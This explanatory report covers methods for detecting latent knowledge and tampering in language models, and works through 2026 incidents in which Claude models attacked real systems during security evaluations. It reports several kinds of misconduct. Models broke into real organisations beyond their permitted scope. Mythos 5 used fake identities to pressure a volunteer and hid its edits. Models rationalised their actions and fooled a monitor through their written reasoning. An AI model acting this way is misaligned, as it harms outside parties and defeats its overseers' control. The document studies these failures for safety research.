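All these tests rely on the model's behavior. Engineers who can access the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, can also train a probe on them. A probe is a small classifier that predicts, for example, whether a statement is true. If the probe correctly predicts "true" where the model outputs "false", the model may have encoded the right answer without giving it.

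Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to follow a false rule on questions they could also answer correctly. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 tasks, producing 96 "quirky" models. Each model learned to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to follow the false rule when the name was Bob. For addition, Bob's rule was to accept a sum if its first digit was one too high. For pairs of sentences, his rule depended on whether the second contained a word like "never" or "nobody", the same shortcut that ordinary models had learned from that kind of data.

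The experimenters trained probes only on Alice's questions and tested them on Bob's. They scored each probe by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random true case above a random false one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They then expressed the result as a share of the gap between a poor probe and a good one:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{AUROC} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{ceiling}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}$$

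The floor came from a probe trained to predict Bob's false answers, and the ceiling from one trained on the truth in Alice's contexts. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between them. When it was trained on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest ones, it recovered 75%, with an AUROC of 0.79 compared with a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87. So the models largely represented the right answer while giving the wrong one.

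Probes on the middle layers mostly tracked the truth, but those on later layers sometimes tracked what the model was about to say. These are the same on Alice's questions, so you can't tell from the training data which one a probe has learned. This is a small-scale version of the problem of the two reporters in the diamond vault. Mallen and colleagues could tell the probes apart because they had the true answers to Bob's questions. They suggested using the earliest layer that does nearly as well as the best one on the training questions, which is sensible but doesn't guarantee that the probe tracks the truth.

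These models also had to stay able to compute the right answer, since each still had to answer correctly for Alice. A model that learned only the false rule might never compute the right answer, leaving a probe nothing to find. The 89% therefore measures how well probes work when a model has the knowledge, but is little evidence of how often models have it in real failures.

Later researchers have tried to extract more from a model's internals than a single true-or-false reading. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes several methods that train a second network to interpret activations, and proposes instead to train an alternate persona inside the model that can report on its internal states. *MechELK* (2026) describes a method that finds the parts of a network that seem to carry a fact, intervenes on them to check that they matter, and strengthens them to bring the fact out. The paper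 reports finding latent knowledge in 78.3% of cases where the model's answer was wrong or evasive. That figure is hard to interpret for real errors, because nobody has an independent record of what the model knew.

### Detecting tampered measurements

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* describes a harder test, in which nobody has correct labels for the suspicious cases. One of its four data sets represents the diamond vault with short Python programs. A "robber" and a "protector" each run code, and three measurements then check the vault's maximum shine, its maximum hardness and whether its printed contents include the word "Diamond". In some programs, the robber takes the diamond while other code makes all three checks pass. The experimenters wrote these tricks rather than training an AI to tamper.

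Researchers first trained a model to predict the measurements from the code. The task was then to separate real successes from faked ones, using only the measurements and a trusted set of simple programs with no tampering. The fixes that work on Waterbirds fail here because the faked successes have the same labels as the real ones, and nobody knows which are which.

The most successful method uses failed tampering. If someone fakes only two of the three measurements, the readings contradict each other, and the overseers can see that something is wrong. The experimenters trained a probe to distinguish these contradictory cases from trusted ones, then used it on cases where all the measurements looked good. With one small code model, the probe's AUROC was 0.93, so it ranked a genuine success above a faked one in 93% of pairs.

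Results on the other data sets were worse. One consisted of stories written by GPT-4 in which an AI has to reach a profit target and sometimes shows the auditor a fake version of the bank's website. The same kind of probe helped there but was far from perfect. In another, the measurements were test cases for a program, and a faked success was a wrong program that passed them all. No method did better than the simplest baselines on that data set.

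It is also unclear what the probes learned in the vault experiment. Replacing the Python keywords and common words with random letters hardly changed the results, which suggests that the models were mostly matching patterns without using their knowledge of the language. A tampering detector can therefore rely on a shortcut of its own. Nobody trained a model to evade the detectors, either. A reader quoted in *benchmarks for measurement tampering detection* also objects that nobody can build robust, redundant measurements for most of the important tasks people want AI to do. If so, there will often be no contradictory readings to learn from.

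### Facts that models encode but don't state

Quirky models give false answers because someone trained them to. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked whether ordinary models also encode facts that they fail to state. For each question they collected right and wrong candidate answers, scored them all, and defined knowledge as

$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the right answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs of one right and one wrong answer}}$$

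The score can be external, such as the probability the model assigns to the answer, or internal, from a probe on its activations. A model has hidden knowledge if the internal score gives a clearly higher $K$ than every external score.

One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Google's Gemma 2 gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012. The two right answers and four wrong ones form eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The model's probabilities ranked the right answer higher in three of these pairs, asking the model whether each answer was true did so in five, and the probe did so in all eight. The probe ranked "Volvo Buses" first, but the model never wrote that answer in 1,000 attempts.

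The researchers asked three open models roughly 1,700 such questions, on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. The internal measure exceeded the best external one by 40% on average, though the gap was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. On 7.2% of the questions, the model never produced a correct answer in 1,000 attempts, but the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one.

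This makes unreported knowledge look common, but "knowledge" here means ranking right answers above wrong ones. The probe's first choice, "Volvo Buses", scored 0.465, so even that answer was rated more likely wrong than right. Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 attempts raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. All three models were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

The result matters for incidents because these models could recognise some facts that they couldn't retrieve, even though they weren't concealing anything. A person can similarly fail to recall a name and still pick it out of a list. If a probe finds that the backup agent encoded "live database", that alone doesn't show that the agent concealed the fact. Engineers would first have to show that the agent used the information.

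### Is this for the normal reason?

Unlike a probe, mechanistic anomaly detection, which ARC proposed in 2022, doesn't require anyone to decide in advance what to look for. It starts from a large set of cases in which a behaviour is known to have a good cause, and looks for an explanation of how the network produces that behaviour. For a new case, it checks whether the same explanation applies. In the vault, the diamond normally appears on camera because light reflects off a diamond that stays where it is. If a robber swaps it for a perfect fake between two frames, the picture doesn't change, but the normal explanation no longer holds.

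One of the test problems on ARC's list is very close to the question here. A language model is writing a story in which a character answers a factual question incorrectly. The model may not know the answer, or it may know the answer and think that the character doesn't. The text is the same in both cases, so any difference has to be in how the network produced it.

In supervised runs, the backup agent deleted hundreds of files because it had classified them as unneeded backups. If it mistook the live database for another unneeded backup, the same internal process led to that deletion, and the case should look normal. If it recognised the database as live and deleted it anyway, a different process was probably responsible, and the case should look abnormal. But if the agent had always aimed to free as much space as possible, even a knowing deletion would look normal, because that aim also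 produced its harmless deletions.

ARC had no satisfactory definition of an explanation when it proposed this, but cruder versions already work in easy settings. Mallen and colleagues collected the outputs of their probes at every layer into one list of numbers $v$ for each question. They calculated the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of these lists over Alice's easy questions, then measured how unusual a new case was:

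$$d(v) = \sqrt{(v-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(v-\mu)}$$

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a case is from the typical one, adjusted for how much each number normally varies. It separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95, without any examples of Bob in training. A high distance shows that something in the processing is different, but not what, and an honest agent that meets an unfamiliar kind of file might also produce one.

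There may also be a limit in principle to what such tests can detect. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* considers whether two mechanisms could be different yet impossible to tell apart with a reasonable amount of computation. It uses quick tests for prime numbers as an example. The simplest of these checks for a property that all primes have, but a few composite numbers, such as 561, also have it for almost every value one might try. A number can therefore pass because it is prime or because it is one of these exceptions, and the result doesn't show which. Mechanisms that can't be told apart may be rare in practice.

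### Confident errors that detectors miss

Spurious correlations make a model's confidence an unreliable sign of whether it knew the answer or guessed, though engineers often use confidence as a rough substitute for all these tests. The surname experiment in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* showed this. The researchers invented 20,000 people with names, birth cities, employers and other attributes, and trained small language models on half of them. A setting $\rho$ controlled how often a surname determined an attribute, so surnames carried no information at $\rho=0$ and determined the attribute nine times out of ten at $\rho=0.9$.

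They then asked the models about people who weren't in their training data, and tried to detect the invented answers. Some detectors used the model's uncertainty about its own words, and one was a linear probe on its activations. Several worked well when there was no correlation ($\rho=0$), but got much worse as the correlation grew. Training the models to say "I don't know" about unfamiliar people also became less effective, and models with a billion parameters did no better than those with 100 million.

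The researchers looked for the same effect in finished models using a public set of factual questions. They estimated the strength of each association by how often the things named in the question and in the model's answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles. Models, including GPT-5, were more confident and consistent when the association was stronger, even when they were wrong. On two open models, every detector got worse as the association grew stronger, and most were barely better than guessing on the strongest associations. The researchers had no access to GPT-5's activations, so they could test only its confidence and consistency. Shared articles are also an imperfect measure of spurious association, because they may reflect real connections.

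In the artificial data, the models had no way to determine where an unseen person was born, so these errors are purely confusion. That helps explain why the probe failed. It had learned to detect signs that a model was inventing an answer, and a strong correlation makes an invented answer look like a remembered one. When a probe detects nothing wrong with a false statement, the model may represent the statement as true. But the engineers may also have probed the wrong layer, or the probe itself may have learned a shortcut, so a negative result is only weak evidence of confusion.

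The table sets out what each observation suggests about the backup agent.

| Observation | What it suggests | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A fresh copy, asked neutrally, gives the same false answer | Confusion | The model may hide the fact or repeat what people would believe |
| A fresh copy gives the right answer | Knowledge was within reach | The agent may not have considered the question when it acted |
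| The chain of thought states the truth before the act | Knowledge | The agent may have argued itself out of it before acting |
| The chain of thought states a false belief | Confusion, weakly | Written reasons can omit the real ones |
| The agent stops when given the fact, but not when given only a warning | Confusion | The fact may also matter to a wrong goal |
| The agent carries on, and a fresh copy accepts the fact | It wasn't acting on the false belief | The agent may have overlooked the new evidence |
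| A probe reads the truth while the answer is false | The truth is encoded | The agent may not have used it |
| A probe detects nothing wrong with a false answer | Confusion, weakly | The probe may be in the wrong layer or rely on a shortcut |
| The activations look like those in ordinary, harmless cases | Confusion | A wrong goal present since training looks ordinary too |
| The model is confident and consistent | Neither | Spurious correlations also produce confident, consistent errors |

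## A worked diagnosis: Claude models that attacked real systems in 2026

In 2026, several Claude models broke into the computer systems of real organisations during security exercises. Anthropic, which develops Claude, first attributed this mostly to confusion, because its prompts had told the models they were in a simulation. Six weeks later, it withdrew much of that explanation.

The exercises were capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model receives a fictional scenario and has to break into a machine on a closed network to find a hidden piece of information, the flag. Anthropic uses such exercises to measure how well a new model could carry out a cyberattack, so the models ran without the filters that normally block this kind of work. Every prompt stated that there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. None of the prompts listed which systems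 were part of the exercise.

### The first diagnosis

After OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its old test runs in July. It found three incidents and described them on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

In four runs of the same exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 failed to get the flag from its fictional target, then found a real company with a nearly identical name. Each time, the model eventually recognised in its chain of thought that the company's system was real, but it continued the attack. In two of the runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

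Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, expecting the fictional company to install it. Early in the run, it wrote that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but it then convinced itself again that it was in a simulation. It didn't recognise the genuine organisations that vouched for the security of its connections, and it took the system date of 2026 as proof that the environment was staged. Fifteen real systems installed the package, and Mythos 5 used access it gained from one of them to enter a security company's database. It assumed the scanners that had installed the package were scripted parts of the simulation.

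The third model was an unreleased Anthropic research model. It lost contact with its target and broke into an unrelated company's system, which it believed was part of the exercise. It stopped after realising that the company was real.

Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models were following the exercise's instructions, and it was arguably reasonable for them to believe the prompt. The newest of the three models stopped on its own. Anthropic thought this was consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but warned that three uncontrolled cases couldn't establish a trend.

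The date error is a good example of confusion caused by distribution shift. A model whose training data end in 2025 has seen few genuine records from 2026, so a correct date can look invented to it. But confusion about whether the target was real doesn't explain Opus 4.7's behaviour, because that model had identified its target as a real system. The diagnosis of Mythos 5 relied on the model's written reasoning, which can leave out what drove a decision.

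### A fourth incident and a new explanation

On 9 September, Anthropic published a much longer study, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which added an incident from January that the first search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable, so it tried to end the exercise. A fault in the test software prevented this, and seven later attempts to give up also failed. The model then broke into a third party's machine and read one person's private information.

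This model never described its surroundings as simulated. In 87% of its reasoning steps, it treated the machines it attacked as part of the exercise, and in 1% it suggested that they might belong to someone else. It never asked whether it had permission. Its attempts to quit are evidence against the idea that it would do anything to get the flag. Anthropic was less worried about this incident than about the others.

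Anthropic now blamed the incidents as a group on two faults in the models. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies its actions. The other was recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing the task even when this could do harm. The company also said it should not have made such strong claims in July about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had said.

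### What changed the judgement about Mythos 5

The researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs that the model had received during the incident, one at a time and without the rest of the record. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly reached that conclusion in only three of its actions, about 1%. In 72% it described what it saw as part of the simulation, and in the rest it did not address whether the systems were real.

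Some of this gap is reasonable. The copies had no prompt telling them that the network was closed, and they were answering a direct question that the original model was free to ignore. Suppose the model began with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of a simulation. An output twice as likely to come from the real internet would lower the odds only to about 50 to 1, and the model could fairly set it aside. But ten independent outputs of that strength would favour the real internet by a factor of $2^{10}=1{,}024$, making it about 91% likely. A model that dismisses each output separately will never notice this. In practice the outputs aren't fully independent, because a careful simulation would imitate many of them at once, but Mythos 5 saw far more than ten.

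Anthropic also paused the recorded run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model had committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged that they might in about 88% of its answers. The share had fallen to about 15% by action 250 of about 1,880, and it was close to zero when the model published the package. The model had recognised the danger at first and then convinced itself there was none, much as the backup agent noticed that a database was in use and later decided it wasn't.

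Some of its answers are harder to explain as sincere belief. When the researchers described a question as a private note that the operators wouldn't read, the share of answers acknowledging possible harm rose from 13% to 27%. A belief about the network shouldn't depend on who will read the answer. The researchers also asked the model why it was continuing after it had admitted some chance of harm. In 56% of these cases, it then claimed to be certain that everything was simulated, and in 7% it stopped or scaled back its actions. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. Asked why it was proceeding, it called that estimate "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1–2% or less.

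The most informative tests were replays from chosen points in the recorded run, often after the researchers had edited the record. The table shows what happened when they added information at points where Mythos 5 was about to do something harmful.

| Added to the record | What Mythos 5 did |
|---|---|
| Signs that the network was real | It said the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from 11%, but went ahead in about 45%, much as before |
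| A plain statement that the host was live on the public internet | It never continued by the original route, but in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to publish the package |
| A reminder of which systems were in scope, just before its next step | It stopped in 90% of replays |
| The same reminder, three steps earlier | It stopped in 40% of replays |

The most natural reading is that Mythos 5 preferred not to attack real systems, but would stop only if it was certain that they were real. The signs in the first row did not reduce the attacks, which suggests that it was not attacking only because it was sure that the network was simulated. It also seems to have cared whether its targets were real, because the plain statement in the second row did reduce the attacks. On this reading, the fault was in how it acted when it was unsure, and better knowledge of the network would only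 partly have corrected it.

The scope reminder is a different kind of test because it gives an instruction but no new fact about the network. Its effect faded as the model took more steps. Anthropic called this a momentum effect and saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied in depth.

### Reading the model's internals

Anthropic also looked for signs that the model's activations were inconsistent with what it wrote. One tool, a natural language autoencoder, turns activations into a written description. Mythos 5 explicitly called the environment simulated in 234 of its actions. For 44 of these (19%), the tool's description indicated that the environment was real. A second tool found activity related to words like "probably" and "perhaps" slightly more often when the model called the environment simulated (11.6% of positions) than in comparable text (8.2%).

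This is weak evidence of unreported knowledge. The first tool can produce false descriptions, and its 19% would be more informative if compared with how often it gives the same description for networks that really are simulated. Anthropic considered the results inconclusive on their own and found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest.

One of Anthropic's automatic monitors also missed most of this behavior because of the written reasoning. The monitor uses another language model to review an agent's record after the fact. In a test, it flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, but about half when researchers removed the chain of thought and left only the messages, commands and results. With the chain of thought included, the monitor had accepted Mythos 5's claim that everything was simulated and concluded that nothing harmful was happening, much as the company's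 investigators had in July.

### The model that stopped, and the one that didn't

The research model's decision to stop was the most encouraging fact in the July report. But when Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. If each stretch of ten actions were an independent chance to stop, the model would have about a 43% chance of stopping within a hundred actions. If whatever kept it going in one stretch also kept it going in the next, it might never stop. Anthropic didn't know which of these was closer to the truth.

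This model did at least investigate whether the internet was real, but after roughly 50,000 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning, it wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation. It interpreted 31% of the evidence from that period as pointing to the real internet, while a separate copy that saw each piece alone interpreted 66% that way. The mistake wasn't a fluke, since the model reached the same conclusion 75% of the time when the researchers replayed the investigation.

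The model's actions depended on what it believed. In replays from the point where it had originally stopped, it always stopped if the researchers began its reasoning with a statement that the environment was real, and never stopped if they began it with a statement that the internet was simulated. When they showed it only unambiguous evidence during the investigation, it attacked none of the real targets, but it always started looking for simulated ones. When they gave it permission to abandon a broken exercise without penalty, it did so every time within four steps of losing its target. Confusion therefore explains much of this model's behaviour, but the confusion came from its search for some way to finish the task.

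Opus 4.7 had a different false belief, that it was authorised to access the system. When asked during the attack, it said 89% of the time that the company was real and 75% of the time that it was authorised. It interacted with the real system in about 69% of unmodified replays. Adding evidence that the company had existed for years left the rate almost unchanged, at 67%. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted lowered it to 23%, and those interactions were mostly harmless reading. An explicit prohibition from the operator lowered it to zero.

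This looks like confusion about permission. But a notice that forbids access also works as a warning, so these replays can't fully establish whether the model lacked a fact or an instruction. The model also made little effort to find out, questioning who owned the system or whether it had permission in only 1.5% of replays. When the researchers asked who exactly had authorised it, and whether this covered a real company's live system, it always conceded that it had no permission. That question strongly suggests the answer, so the concession is weaker evidence that the model had known all along.

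### A shortcut learned from simulations

Anthropic couldn't find a single cause in training, but it offered a partial explanation that has the form of a spurious correlation. Many of Claude's training environments are simulations, so an unsure model may lean towards concluding that it is in one. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model did something reckless, dishonest or destructive to an imitation website or program on the grounds that nothing was real. That was true in training, so the habit did no damage until the model encountered real systems.

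This could also explain why separate copies judged the evidence so differently, though nobody has tested it directly. If the model had learned to associate being given a task with being in a simulation, the copies lacked that cue, because they had single outputs to assess and no exercise to complete.

The same correlation could produce a wrong goal. In a sealed exercise, a model whose goal is to capture the flag behaves the same as one whose goal is to capture it without harming outsiders, because there are no outsiders. Training there can't favour the second goal over the first, just as levels with the coin always at the end couldn't teach the CoinRun agent to pursue the coin rather than the end of the level. The two models behave differently only when the exercise is open to the outside world or can't be solved as intended. In three of the four Claude incidents, the model turned to real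 systems after its assigned target had become unreachable or had withstood a long attack.

Anthropic had built some training tasks that supply the missing exceptions. These tasks can't be completed legitimately, and the model is rewarded only for accepting failure. The company trained one version of Mythos 5 with a few early tasks of this kind and one without, then chose the version without them, partly because employees found it much more usable. It now considers this a mistake. In a later experiment, it took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and continued training it with a wider range of these tasks. In simulated tests scored from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning, this version had a median score of 2, compared with 4 for the released model. A language model assigned the scores, and the tests covered only 12 scenarios, so the result supports the remedy but doesn't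 show how well it would work on real systems.

### The UK institute's incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a related incident in July. This time the internet connection was intentional. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a capture-the-flag exercise with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. This happened in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 and one of the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

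In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure a volunteer to approve it. The volunteer refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. In the four incidents that Anthropic had studied, the models never tried to hide what they did.

The institute found that its own set-up had contributed, because a mistake in the prompt led the agent in some runs to believe that no solution existed within the rules. But the agent also broke the rules in some runs where it had the instructions it needed. In August, the institute said it couldn't tell how far the agent had believed it was in a fictional scenario.

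On 23 October, the institute and the company published separate investigations. The institute held that a secure environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves well, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) treats alignment as an additional part of what went wrong. Alignment was also part of what went wrong in the earlier incidents, because a configuration mistake explains how Claude reached the internet but not what it did there. The July choice between an operational failure and an alignment failure was therefore partly a false one.

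Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examined the nine runs with Mythos 5. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of replays from one point in the record, while three other models did so in 0–13%. The situation therefore probably would not have led every capable model to attack, although the other models were continuing a record that Mythos 5 had written.

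Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that the rate fell from 83% to 13% when the researchers edited Mythos 5's own notes before the attack began to warn the model that it might harm real people. Once the attack was under way, the momentum effect appeared again in a stronger form. The model stopped by itself in 2% of replays, and in only 5% when the researchers inserted explicit evidence that it was dealing with real developers. It seemed to conclude from its own progress notes that the plan had already been approved as sound.

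### Did Mythos 5 believe what it was told?

The institute ran its experiments in simulated copies of the original exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. In some experiments, the researchers stated clearly that the target was a real person with no part in the evaluation. According to Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5*, this did not reduce the rate of attacks.

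If the model had believed the statement, carrying on would be strong evidence against confusion. But a model trained on many simulations has good reason to doubt such a statement, and in these experiments the doubt was justified, because the "real person" was simulated. A model that disbelieves a false statement and carries on hasn't shown that it would knowingly hurt someone.

Järviniemi and colleagues have a partial answer to this objection. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. A model that disbelieved the statement should have said that nobody would be harmed. But the question may have prompted a thought that played no part in the decision to attack, and in September the model's answers to such questions had changed with their wording. It would help to sort replays by whether the model's unprompted reasoning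 accepts that the target is real, then compare attack rates between the two groups.

According to Infobae's October report, Mythos 5 argued that the software project's maintainers were part of the simulation but described other users in the same conversation as real. This counts against the explanation that the model assumed everything was simulated. A bias towards conclusions that permit the attack explains the distinction better, because the maintainers were the people the model needed to deceive.

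The two organisations' experiments seem to conflict on whether a warning works. Anthropic's edit to the model's notes cut the attack rate sharply, while the institute's statement did not. The source may explain the difference, since a model's own notes are more credible than someone else's claim in a test. Anthropic's edit also mentioned possible harm, so the model may have responded to the warning as well as to the fact. In the September replays, a statement of fact with no warning blocked the original plan, but it appeared as output from the network itself.

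On this evidence, Mythos 5's behaviour fits best with an aim of finishing the task that was strong enough to distort its reasoning about the facts. Confusion is too generous a diagnosis. The model held, or at least stated, a false belief, and removing all doubt sometimes stopped it. But it reached that belief by discounting evidence it could interpret correctly elsewhere, and it often went ahead after admitting that the belief might be wrong. Deliberate concealment isn't well supported either.

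### Why newer models do better

For the September assessment, Anthropic built a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted systems, and ran it 150 times. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or breaking into a third party's system, in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. The results mainly show that Mythos 5 was unusually bad. They don't show steady progress from one generation to the next, because the older Opus 4.7 took such actions in 22% of runs.

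Replays of the actual incidents gave similar but uneven results. The table shows roughly how often each model declined to take the harmful step.

| Incident replayed | Model that caused it | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 publishes the package | 23% | 100% | 85% |
| Research model attacks neighbouring systems | near 0% | near 0% | 75% |
| Opus 4.7 finds the real company | 17% | 48% | 82% |

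The institute and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or greater awareness of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic favoured the training explanation in its September assessment, and its experiment with impossible tasks supports that view.

A model that suspects a test may behave worse or better than it would in ordinary use. It may do harm because it thinks nothing is real, as Mythos 5 apparently did, or it may behave well because it thinks someone is checking its conduct. In Anthropic's simulated exercise, the newer models took severely harmful actions only when they wrote that the environment was fake, and they wrote this less often than Mythos 5. This is good news if their written reasoning is complete, but the results would look the same if they had learned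 to suspect a test without writing it down.

The two organisations also disagree about how to judge harm done by a model that believes it is in a simulation. Anthropic considers such behaviour less concerning when there are clear signs of a simulation, because the model's belief is then justified. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat it as important evidence of an alignment failure even then. The institute's position is safer for a model that can't reliably tell a simulation from the real thing, but it would also count some models as misaligned for what they did after correctly recognising a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues also found similar results in models from other developers, so fixing whatever went wrong in Mythos 5's training wouldn't solve the whole problem.

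### METR's investigation

Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR, an independent evaluator, to investigate the four incidents. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information. The initial term was eight weeks, with an option to extend. The UK institute said in August that it intended to have METR review its own incident.

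METR has since published two other studies of Anthropic. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October, is a fairly brief assessment based only on the company's internal risk report from August. The second, published on 5 November, covers how Anthropic uses AI in its own research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, it is separate from METR's investigation of the hacking incidents. METR appears not to have published findings from that investigation by then, so almost every figure about the four incidents still comes from Anthropic, which trained the models. Language models produced many of those figures by grading transcripts that no person had fully checked.

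## How to judge whether a failure is dangerous

A network that labels a gull a landbird and a self-driving car that mistakes a pedestrian for a stationary object may both have relied on a cue that usually works, but only the car's mistake could kill someone. The danger depends largely on the system's role: whether it advises or acts, how much it controls, how many copies of it would make the same mistake, how soon people would notice the damage, and whether they could repair it.

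### Low and high stakes

Paul Christiano drew the basic distinction in *Low-stakes alignment* (2021). A situation is low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, and care only about the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. For example, a film recommender may recommend poor films for a week after a distribution shift, but its developers can retrain it on that week's cases, and they have lost little by not anticipating the shift.

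To make this precise, let $\rho$ be the most that one decision can cost if the system behaves well from then on. Let $k$ be the delay, counted in decisions, before retraining can take account of a decision. Over $T$ decisions, the aim is to keep the total loss, compared with a system that always does what people want, within a constant multiple of

$$\rho\,k\,\sqrt{T}$$

Dividing by $T$ gives a loss per decision of about $\rho k/\sqrt{T}$, which shrinks the longer the system runs. With 10,000 decisions and $k=1$, this is a hundredth of $\rho$. With $k=100$ it is $\rho$, so the bound is uninformative. Slow correction can weaken the guarantee just as large single errors can, so the quantity to keep small is $\rho k$, the damage the system can do before anyone retrains it.

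Mathematicians can prove such a bound only for loss functions with a simple bowl shape. Neural networks don't have such loss functions, but Christiano thought a similar result would hold for them in practice. Retraining also needs a signal that identifies the bad decisions, and people who can't recognise them will supply the wrong labels. Low-stakes settings can still be harmful. Christiano imagined a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of days, yet which could still deteriorate through a thousand small steps that nobody understood.

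In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Benjamin Plaut, a researcher at Berkeley, prefers to call the harm that makes a decision high-stakes "irreparable" rather than "irreversible", because people can adequately repair some errors that they can't reverse. In the case of the agent that deleted a live database, a company with a backup from the night before would lose a day of records and could compensate its customers. Without a backup, the same command, based on the same belief, would destroy the records permanently. The stakes depend partly on arrangements outside the model, which are often much easier to change than the model.

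### Delay, advice and authority

People notice an error sooner when something independent of the model reveals it. If an agent deletes a database, customers who can't log in will reveal the problem within minutes. If the agent instead corrupts a few records each night, the company may overwrite all its good backups before anyone notices, and can then no longer repair the records.

When a model only gives advice, a person may reject its errors. This protects people only if that person has time, pays attention and can judge the matter without the model. A radiologist can look at a scan that a network has marked as healthy, but a manager who reads a model's summary of 10,000 pages usually can't check what it left out.

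An agent's permissions limit how much harm its errors can do. For example, an agent that can only read a database can't delete it. But developers can be wrong about what an agent is able to do, as Anthropic was when it told its models that they had no internet access when they did. An agent's good record under narrow permissions is also weak evidence that it will behave well under wider ones, because new permissions are a distribution shift, and Friedl and colleagues point out that observed behaviour allows only limited predictions about decisions after a shift.

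### Errors that copies share

Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of a model, and each copy fails on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, an average of ten copies fail each day, and more than 20 fail on fewer than one day in 500. If every copy instead relies on the same cue, and that cue fails on 1% of days, the average is still ten failures a day, but all 1,000 copies fail on those days and none fail on the others.

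A support team that can repair 20 failures a day would handle the independent errors but be overwhelmed by the shared one. The team might also have no warning, because the company has an even chance of going 69 days without a failure.

A shared cue also makes it less useful to ask several copies of a model and take the majority answer. If each of three copies errs 1% of the time, the majority errs about 0.03% of the time when their errors are independent, but still 1% of the time when a shared cue makes them fail on the same inputs. Buying models from different developers may help less than expected, since image-text models with different designs and training data lost accuracy on the same changes of background. However, a single correction can fix a shared error in every copy.

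In December 2023, a driverless Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards at an unusual angle. A few minutes later, another Waymo car hit the same pickup. The software in both cars had mispredicted how the pickup would move, and Waymo later updated the software across its whole fleet.

### Can confusion cause a catastrophe?

One argument for worrying less about confusion is that large-scale harm takes skill. A system would have to gain and keep access to important resources and overcome the people who tried to stop it, and a system with false beliefs would probably fail somewhere along the way. This argument is plausible for a system that starts with little power, but much less so when people have already given the system control of something dangerous.

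On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman crossing the road with her bicycle. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported on the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. According to Smart Cities Dive, the car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept changing its label for her. *Blind Spot*, another account of the investigation, explains that each new label reset the tracking of her movement, so the software didn't detect that she was moving into the car's path.

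With 1.5 seconds left, the car's software treated the pedestrian as a stationary obstacle and planned to swerve around her. It then classified her as a moving bicycle and abandoned the plan. Uber had disabled the system's emergency braking and steering because they behaved erratically, so the car only began to slow down gradually. At 40 miles per hour, a car covers about 100 metres in 5.6 seconds but only 21 metres in the last 1.2 seconds.

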